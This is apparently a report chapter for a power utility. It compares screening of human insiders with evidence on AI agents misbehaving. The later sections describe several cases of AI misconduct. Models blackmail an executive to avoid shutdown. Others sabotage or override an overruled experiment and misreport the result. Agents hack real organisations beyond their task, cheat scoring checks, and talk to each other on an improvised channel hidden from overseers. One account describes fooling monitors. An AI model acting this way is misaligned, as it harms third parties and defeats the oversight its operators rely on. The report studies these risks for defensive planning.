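The Personnel Reliability Program removes people much more readily than the clearance system does. Each year in the mid-1970s, the Pentagon decertified about 5,000 of roughly 120,000 people, or 4%, often for drug or alcohol abuse. Those figures are a poor guide to current numbers because they are old and come from a much larger nuclear force. The program can err on the side of removal partly because people who lose certification move to other duties and don't necessarily lose their careers.

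No insider is publicly known to have set off or stolen a US nuclear weapon. Supporters of the reliability program can fairly cite this record, but locks, guards and the two-person rule also help prevent such acts, and nobody has tested how the weapons force would do without the program. The murders and suicides among certified staff at the Bangor submarine base show that certification can miss people who are close to a crisis.

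At nuclear power plants, roughly a thousand people a year fail drug or alcohol tests or otherwise break the testing rules. Most are applicants who have not yet gained access. A first failed test can mean a suspension of as little as 14 days, while someone who tries to cheat the test loses access permanently. Workers who already have access fail random tests less often than applicants fail theirs. This is about the best evidence from any of the four programs, because it is what we would expect if testing filters out drug users and discourages drug use among the rest. However, it is only evidence about drug use, and a sober saboteur would pass the tests.

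Background checks at these plants have also let through someone with extreme views. Sharif Mobley, an American, worked as a laborer at several nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and later went to Yemen, where the authorities arrested him in 2010 as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. There is no evidence that he harmed any of the plants, and he may have radicalized after some of the checks, which would make those checks more outdated than mistaken.

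Laboratories must put staff through an FBI check before letting them handle highly dangerous pathogens. The check looks for disqualifying facts listed in federal law, such as a felony conviction, a dishonorable discharge, unlawful drug use or commitment to a mental institution. The FBI disqualifies well under 1% of the people it checks, perhaps because few people with such histories apply or because laboratories turn them away first. For the most dangerous of these pathogens, laboratories must also assess each person's suitability themselves and keep monitoring it. The government added that requirement after the anthrax letters of 2001, and no public data show how many people have been removed because of it.

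### Spies who passed

Three of the most damaging American spies worked for years in agencies that took screening seriously.

| Spy | Employer | Time from first spying to arrest | Polygraph record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames | CIA | Nearly 9 years, 1985–1994 | Passed in 1986 and 1991 |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI | About 21 years, with breaks, 1979–2001 | Never took one in his FBI career |
| Ana Montes | Defense Intelligence Agency | About 17 years, until 2001 | Passed in 1994 |

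All three also held clearances and had been through background investigations. Ames, who sold the names of Soviet agents working for the CIA, paid $540,000 in cash for a house and drove a Jaguar on a government salary. He told colleagues that his wife's family was rich. One colleague reported his spending in 1989, but the CIA took years to investigate his finances. Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, raised suspicions about him in 1990, but the bureau did not pursue them.

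Montes is the harder case for a screening program. Like a minority of insiders, she arrived with hostile intentions. She was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and the checks on new staff missed her. Modern financial checks might have caught Ames sooner, but they would have found very little on Montes, who spied because she opposed US policy in Latin America and took no salary for it. A colleague reported her in 1996, but the investigator who interviewed her found her answers plausible and closed the matter.

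This table can't show how often polygraphs fail, because these spies are famous for lasting so long, and a spy whom a polygraph had stopped early would not be on the list. By contrast, Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Russia in 1994, did badly in routine polygraph tests in late 1995. The results helped draw investigators' attention to him, and the FBI arrested him about a year later.

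The three passed tests matter more for their effect on everyone else's judgment. The National Research Council warned that officials who trust the polygraph too much may relax other precautions for people who have passed. A test that misses most spies can therefore do harm, because a spy who passes appears honest. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the committee, called the polygraph a "blunt instrument" in the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002).

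### Bruce Ivins and the signs that people ignore

Someone noticed something in each of those cases, and also in the case of Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The FBI concluded that he mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people and made 17 others ill in 2001. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. Some of his colleagues never accepted that he was guilty.

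The evidence on Ivins's fitness to work with anthrax is much less ambiguous. In 2000 he described paranoid and delusional thoughts in emails to a colleague, and he told a counselor that he had planned to poison a young woman. A panel of psychiatrists that reviewed his medical records concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from his job. He kept his access to the laboratory for years after the attacks. The FBI's list of disqualifying facts would not have excluded him, because it includes commitment to a mental institution and he had been an outpatient.

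In their guide to worst practices for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan say they think organizations fail to act on such signs partly because managers tend to assume that serious insider threats are a problem for other organizations. Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, was advised to remove her Sikh bodyguards after a military assault on Sikhism's holiest temple. She kept them, and two of them shot her in 1984. A related mistake is to believe that background checks have solved the problem, so that odd behavior by a colleague with a clearance must have an innocent explanation.

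Bunn and Sagan also warn that people who see a red flag may not report it or act on it. Before Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, his superiors had seen him defend violent extremism in front of colleagues, yet his official evaluations were favorable. Reporting a colleague takes time, can end a friendship and may bring a complaint in return, while staying silent usually has no consequences for the observer. Responsibility is also often split, so the supervisor, the doctor and the security office each have one piece of information that looks harmless on its own.

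Base rates help explain why supervisors overlook warning signs. Nearly every employee who drinks too much, quarrels with the boss or goes through a bad divorce is harmless. A supervisor who decides that a troubled colleague is no threat will almost always be right, and will learn from experience to ignore the signs. The exfiltration study recorded worrying behavior before many of the arrests, but it had no comparison group to show how many innocent colleagues behaved the same way.

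Stricter rules on mental health would not necessarily help. According to Jones, the Defense Department's adjudicators took about 2.36 million actions from 2012 to 2018. They denied or revoked only 12 clearances for psychological issues alone, and another 380 where there were also other concerns. The department has good reason to reassure people that they won't lose their clearance for seeking treatment, even if these numbers might look lax after Ivins. If employees thought they would lose it, many would hide their problems, and the organization would have more untreated people and fewer warnings. Bunn and Sagan similarly advise organizations to treat disaffected employees better and reward people for raising concerns, and they warn against relying on any single safeguard.

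### The defense of screening, and the trouble with measuring it

Most successes of personnel screening and monitoring go unseen, unlike the failures. Someone who plans to spy may never apply for a job that requires an investigation. An employee tempted to sell a document may decide against it because of the monitoring. Neither case will appear in any database, so a program could have a large effect even if its records show only debts and drunk driving.

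The National Research Council accepted this argument even for the polygraph. It thought testing probably deters some people and leads others to confess, provided they believe the machine works. It also noted that there is no evidence the real machine produces more confessions than a fake one. This deterrence depends on the polygraph's reputation, so it could fade if employees learned how weak the test is.

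Some applicants are also screened out without being denied a clearance. According to Jones, the CIA reported denying 8.5% of initial clearance cases in fiscal 2015, while the State Department reported denying only 0.1%. The State Department wasn't necessarily more lenient, because it could drop applicants at an earlier suitability review, which didn't count as a clearance denial.

The amount of harm that removals prevent depends on how dangerous the removed people would have been, which nobody knows because the government turned them away. In the late 2010s, 5,657 people a year lost or failed to get a Defense Department clearance. Suppose each would otherwise have held one for ten years. If they were no more dangerous than the people who kept their clearances, about 0.36 in a million would have become known spies each year, so a year's removals would prevent 0.02 cases of espionage. If they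 were a hundred times as dangerous, a year's removals would prevent about two cases, compared with the one or two known cases that occur each year among clearance holders. Screening could therefore be nearly useless or could be preventing most espionage.

A government could in principle test whether screening reduces espionage by giving clearances to some people without checking them, but the experiment would be reckless and unlikely to reveal much. Suppose screening halves the rate of espionage. Four million screened people and four million unscreened people would together produce about four known spies a year. Distinguishing a halved rate from chance with reasonable confidence would take nearly 70 known spies, or about 16 years. The experiment would also miss spies who escaped detection, and its results would be biased if investigators watched the unscreened group more closely.

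Comparisons over time are no easier to interpret. If a new monitoring system catches more offenders, the recorded rate of harm rises, and the program looks like a failure in its first years. If the rate falls, the cause might be deterrence, offenders hiding their actions better, or a change in what prosecutors pursue.

The utility can't solve this with data on 60 people. It should keep its background checks, which are fairly cheap and may keep out some people it would never hear about, but it has no sound basis for claiming that they cut the risk by a particular factor. Checking the same records more often would probably add little for operators whose colleagues see them every day.

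The managers can at least measure whether their process works once a warning arrives. They could count the days each alert waits for a decision and check who has the power to take an operator off shift that night. They could also run drills in which a volunteer, with the managers' permission, asks colleagues for a password or tries to enter the control room at an odd hour, and see whether anyone reports it. A drill can reveal whether a report about an operator would reach somebody who would act on it, though not how many operators are dangerous. The CIA, the FBI and Fort Detrick all had trouble getting reports to somebody who would act on them.

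## Estimating how often AI models misbehave on their own

The utility could start from a rough base rate of misconduct by its human operators. Nobody can yet calculate how often AI agents misbehave without an outsider steering them, because few agents have held serious authority for even a year and there is no public count of those that have.

The managers have to work from three kinds of evidence: staged tests, real incidents, and outside assessments. In a staged test, researchers put a model in an invented situation and count how often it does something harmful. These counts help identify what triggers the behavior and allow rough comparisons between models, but the researchers chose the situation, often because it seemed likely to cause trouble. Incidents, in which an agent acts against real people or systems, show that misbehavior also happens outside tests, but reports of them rarely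 include the number of uneventful runs. Outside assessors can combine both kinds of evidence with a developer's confidential information to judge how serious the danger is, usually in words rather than numbers.

### The blackmail test

The best-known staged test is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025. It gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

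The researchers then varied the pressures on the models. Some models acted harmfully when they faced only the threat of replacement, or only a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans. With neither pressure, blackmail almost disappeared. Explicit instructions against such behavior reduced it but did not eliminate it. When asked to consider first whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it concluded it was being tested.

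Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this evaluation, according to The Next Web (2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic brought its models' scores down and gives some reasons for interpreting a score of zero cautiously.

The researchers attribute the misbehavior to a gap in training. Anthropic had taught its earlier models good behavior mostly through chat conversations in which they had no tools. A model in charge of a mailbox apparently fell back on its initial training on huge amounts of text, including science fiction, and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. This explanation fits the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

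The researchers compared several remedies on Sonnet 4. The rates are averages over three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
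| A larger set of those | About 1% |
| A far smaller set of conversations in which the AI advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last row is surprising because the advice conversations look nothing like the test. They involve no tools, and the human faces the dilemma, not the AI. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of those texts related to blackmail.

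Training on imitations of the test improved scores on the test but not on separate, broader audits, while training on the advice conversations improved both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitations, almost stopped blackmailing, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The only other released model that Anthropic trained on such imitations is Haiku 4.5, the first model in the unbroken run of zeros. Its zero may partly reflect practice on near-copies of the test, so the zeros from Opus 4.5 onwards are better evidence.

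Even so, Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which a model would take harmful action that their tests don't detect. Assessing this risk is even harder for outsiders. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether a developer's training just taught its models to game the benchmarks.

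### Are the scenarios fair?

The blackmail scenario is contrived. It gives the model a secret, a deadline and almost no decent way to achieve its goal, a combination that is rare in real offices. If models respond to the scenario as fiction, as Anthropic's own diagnosis suggests, the 96% blackmail rate might reflect the plots of thrillers more than how an agent would behave at work.

A follow-up study partly addresses this complaint. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested newer models from six developers in simulated jobs. In one scenario, the model was a research agent in an AI laboratory that had objected to an experiment on AI welfare grounds and been overruled by its manager. The model could carry out the work, refuse it or keep objecting, so harm and failure weren't its only options.

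Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In the transcript the researchers describe in most detail, it reported the run as a success and admitted what it had done only when asked directly. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, but many of them openly overrode the manager. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 7. Both told the team each time.

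A control room would also have reason to worry about open interference. If an agent tells staff that it won't cut power to a district because it disapproves, they would at least know where the problem was, but the refusal could still let the whole grid collapse.

Another scenario placed GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a payment to himself from investors. In one run the model was too obedient. It helped him mislead the investors and removed the payment from a spreadsheet, though it later refused to falsify board minutes. In another it worked out what he was doing, passed information to the lawyer and, not obedient enough this time, warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop acting.

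Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the laboratory scenario against particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so they don't defend their numbers as estimates of how often such failures happen. A low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would make it fail, and 20 runs are too few to rank models. They argue that the tests are useful because they turn an abstract worry into a specific failure that developers can measure and work on before they give agents more authority. That seems a good reason to run such tests, but it doesn't justify quoting their percentages in a risk assessment.

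The percentages are even harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Claude Opus 4 misbehaved less when it suspected a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro said it suspected one in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is no clear difference. A staged test could therefore overstate or understate how often a model would misbehave in real use.

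*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that behaves correctly under evaluation and diverges only in deployment, and concludes that no test before deployment can detect one. This conclusion follows from the definition, so it doesn't help a manager estimate how common such agents are. A model that hides its failings imperfectly, or doesn't hide them at all, can still fail a test, as Gemini did.

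### Harm outside the script

In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Investigators counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs.

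| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing harm and that preventing it had depended on an alert person.

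The overall rate of 8% (10 out of 122) is a poor summary because the rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and zero for most of the models. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. That can't fully explain the behavior, because agents in other runs overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings.

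After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform (see "The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents"), Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The prompts said that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

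At first Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty setup for this. The models had been told that nothing was real, so they had "arguably reasonably" treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped once it realized its target was real.

Six weeks later, Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of that explanation. It had found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. It had also replayed the runs from key moments with altered evidence to see what would change the models' behavior. It concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task even when that could do harm.

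Mythos 5 behaved worst. It published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and it used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described the environment as simulated. But when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, it acknowledged more risk of harm and mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model had decided to stop, but it kept attacking in most of the replays, so that decision is less reassuring than it first looked.

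Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that it had reached a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. In the replays, it kept engaging with the company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on the system that access wasn't permitted reduced this to 23%, and a firm message from the user reduced it to zero.

These differences help distinguish error from misalignment. Opus 4.7's behavior looks more like a mistake about permission, which clear instructions can correct. Mythos 5's behavior is closer to misalignment, although Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task. Across the incidents, the agents were strongly driven to finish the task, which has little in common with the grievance and greed in the espionage files. A utility that tells its agent to keep the grid stable at all costs should expect the agent to follow that instruction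 literally.

Anthropic then simulated the situation and tested other models in it. Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models do better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved them, or they may be better at recognizing a test. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehavior this severe.

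### Choosing a denominator

Any rate of misbehavior calculated from Anthropic's search depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth incident, the company widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That makes seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower than the first, although the models' behavior is the same and the number of known bad runs rose by only one.

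Neither figure is a general rate of misbehavior. The wider search covered many kinds of tests and training exercises, and in most of those transcripts the model presumably had no chance to attack a real company. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed an agent that did harm without it. Anthropic hasn't published the most informative denominator, which would be the number of runs in which a model had a hard hacking task, an open internet connection and no clear limits.

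The utility would learn more from the rate of misbehavior among agents doing ordinary work, but such rates are hard to find. In one case that Lynch and colleagues mention, an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a widely used programming library, to pressure him into accepting a code change he had rejected. A case like this doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many other agents had a contribution rejected that year and did not retaliate.

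METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had better information than most because companies privately told it about incidents among their own agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) confirms that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behavior, but it doesn't give the number of tasks those agents had completed. The closest thing to a rate comes from hard test tasks. On tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the agent had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs. This is a reason to be cautious about trusting an agent's own report that a long job went well. But cheating on a test is very different from cutting off a city's power, and the rate on short, routine tasks could be quite different.

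### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most thorough outside assessment of this danger so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored the models. METR asked whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

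On agents' means to misbehave, METR found that they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power. METR, which had unusually good access, gave little weight to staged demonstrations and to benchmarks of how readily models misbehave, although this kind of evidence produces the most quotable percentages. It relied more on real incidents, cheating in its own tasks and what the companies' training methods rewarded.

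The findings on opportunity were mixed. The best models had to reason in readable language to do hard tasks, which gives monitors evidence to check, but the companies' monitoring varied in quality. A METR researcher who spent some weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could read his notes would have caught him almost at once, so METR judged that a current model, whose reasoning is visible, would find this very hard to do.

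METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, though not one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

The companies took part on terms that let each withdraw from the exercise without a public announcement and remove confidential details. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It stands by the conclusions. If the arrangement biased the report at all, it probably made the companies look somewhat better.

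### Why METR called the risk low

In an August 2026 assessment of the models it had in use, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that known misalignment should do little harm, that severe undetected misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of what remained.

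Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, give METR's opinion of that argument. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as fairly lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

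So METR and Anthropic both call the risk "low" but disagree about much of the reasoning, which matters more to a utility. A finding that rests on limited capability doesn't apply in the control room, because an agent would need skill, patience and stealth to cause a catastrophe from inside an AI company, but one that already holds the command to disconnect the city only has to issue it once. The utility would be supplying the means and the opportunity, so its safety would depend on the agent's motives, which METR thinks Anthropic's methods are worst at establishing.

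The finding will also soon be out of date, because it applies to models from the summer of 2026 and developers are working hardest on increasing capability.

### From a test to a year in service

The human base rate was a rate per person per year. None of the AI percentages is a rate per year of anything, and converting them takes information that the tests don't produce. A simple version of the conversion is

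expected harmful acts per year = *n* × *q* × *r*

where *n* is the number of decisions the agent makes in a year, *q* is the share of those decisions that put it under pressure like that in the test, and *r* is the chance that it then misbehaves. A staged test measures *r*, for one kind of pressure. It doesn't measure *q* at all, because the researchers create the pressure in every run.

Suppose the utility's agent makes 10,000 decisions a year and *r* is 0.3, roughly the rate for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise. If one decision in a thousand resembles that exercise, the formula gives three harmful acts a year. If only one in ten million does, it gives one about every 3,300 years. Better training that cut *r* to 0.03 would lower either estimate tenfold, which is far less than the 10,000-fold difference between the two guesses about *q*.

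The value of *r* is uncertain. It applies to only one version of one model, and Anthropic's figure fell from about 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for its successors. It might also differ between a test and real use if the model can tell them apart. A test with no incidents doesn't prove that a model is safe, since a model that misbehaves one time in ten has about a one-in-eight chance of completing 20 runs without an incident (see "Comparing the two risks on one scale").

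Runs also differ in how much work they involve. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and in the longest account the agent took more than 1,800 actions before it attacked a real company. A one-hour test would have recorded good behavior, but an agent in the control room would run for months.

The utility can learn something about *q* from its own records. Several of the worst incidents began when an agent couldn't finish its task by legitimate means, or wrongly believed it couldn't. Control-room logs should show how often operators have faced something similar, such as an order they couldn't carry out within the rules, two conflicting instructions, or a failed sensor that left no approved way to balance the grid. If this happened only twice in 20 years, the test percentages apply to a rare situation, but if it happens every winter, the managers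 should assume the agent will face it in its first year.

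## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. Many of the agents were working on tasks that seemed to have no proper solution, and the utility's managers would look for the same situation in their control-room logs.

The intrusion was an outside attack on Hugging Face but an insider case for OpenAI, which had given the agents legitimate access to computers and to an internal service. The agents misused that access. The most detailed account of their behavior is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning.

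### The agents' access

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task describes a flaw in a piece of software, which the model must use to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI runs the test to learn how well a model can hack and what safeguards it needs. To measure the model's full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that OpenAI's products give a model, and no second model reviewed their risky actions.

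Each agent worked in an isolated virtual computer without a direct internet connection. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and gave them no tool for contacting one another. But they could all install software through the same internal service, which had limited internet access. The agents used this service to communicate with one another and to reach the internet.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using with stronger safeguards.

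### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note in the shared service asking other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages there. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. OpenAI (2026) had first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained the flag. Of 100 agents that joined during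 the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. An AI model classified the agents' aims, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications closely.

OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have submitted their flags immediately and received full marks, so they gained nothing from the attack.

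Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

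The agents also attacked OpenAI itself. By July 19 they had administrator access to part of its research infrastructure and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some of these agents ran on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's then-forthcoming Astra, and regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. Shutting down the original model would therefore not have removed the danger.

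### Nearly eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening, starting in late May, when its models were still in training.

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July 5 incident |
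| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | The shared service had crashed under the agents' activity, and responders found signs of unauthorized administrator access | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
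| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous AI system | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 and acknowledged it publicly on July 21 |

The June 27 decision came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has not explained in detail why its staff let the test continue. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so they had an innocent explanation available, as Aldrich Ames's colleagues did for his spending.

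On July 5 the responders treated the problem mainly as a weakness in the software. They fixed the weakness they knew about, and rebuilding the service incidentally erased the message board. Then OpenAI restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet by July 8. A company that caught an employee with a stolen administrator password would probably take other measures besides changing the password.

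Nobody at OpenAI seems to have connected the warning signs in time. Personnel files show the same pattern of scattered warnings and comforting explanations (see "What screening and monitoring of personnel achieve"). In OpenAI's case, it may also have mattered that the signs didn't fit an existing category. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion primarily as a security issue and only later as the result of misaligned behavior.

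OpenAI could read its agents' written reasoning, an advantage no employer has over its staff, and the agents discussed the hacking openly in it. It already ran automated monitors on the reasoning of most agents doing its internal coding work, but not of the agents in these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

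That is plausible, although OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 the responders had an alert but let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Four causes

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns behind the agents' behavior: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and goals that agents picked up from one another.

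The cheating began in training, where a model receives a reward when its work passes an automated check, and rewarded behavior becomes more common. In one exercise, an agent had to re-create a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. This kind of probing became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model.

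The agents also rarely gave up. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to find the board and join in. A human employee given an impossible assignment might complain to a manager, and OpenAI says it is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely.

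The unauthorized communication probably grew out of legitimate teamwork. OpenAI trains its models to share work with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channel, and the more serious cases became more common as training went on. On May 12, for example, an agent that was missing a file left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it.

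Once they could communicate, agents took on each other's goals. One agent hesitated to run commands on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover them. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as authorization and carried on. Two agents had agreed to the action, but neither had the authority to approve it. A utility that replaced both operators in its two-person rule with copies of one model could end up with the same kind of agreement (see "Dividing authority between people and AI systems").

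This last cause also makes it harder to distinguish misalignment from compromise. Nobody outside OpenAI was directing the agents, but many of them were following instructions from a source that had no authority to give them. The board provided no reliable way to confirm who had written a message, so a hostile person who gained access to it might also have been able to give the agents orders.

### Agents that knew and went on

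METR found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. Many noted in their reasoning that it was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined.

Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the activity on the board "clearly unethical." Others were inconsistent in what they objected to. An agent involved in the hacking asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The agents dropped the idea but went ahead with the attack on Hugging Face.

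None of the agents told a human about the intrusion. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only between three and six agents that had considered it. Human colleagues don't reliably report each other, but they did report both Ames and Ana Montes years before their arrests. The control room's managers couldn't assume that one copy of a model would report another.

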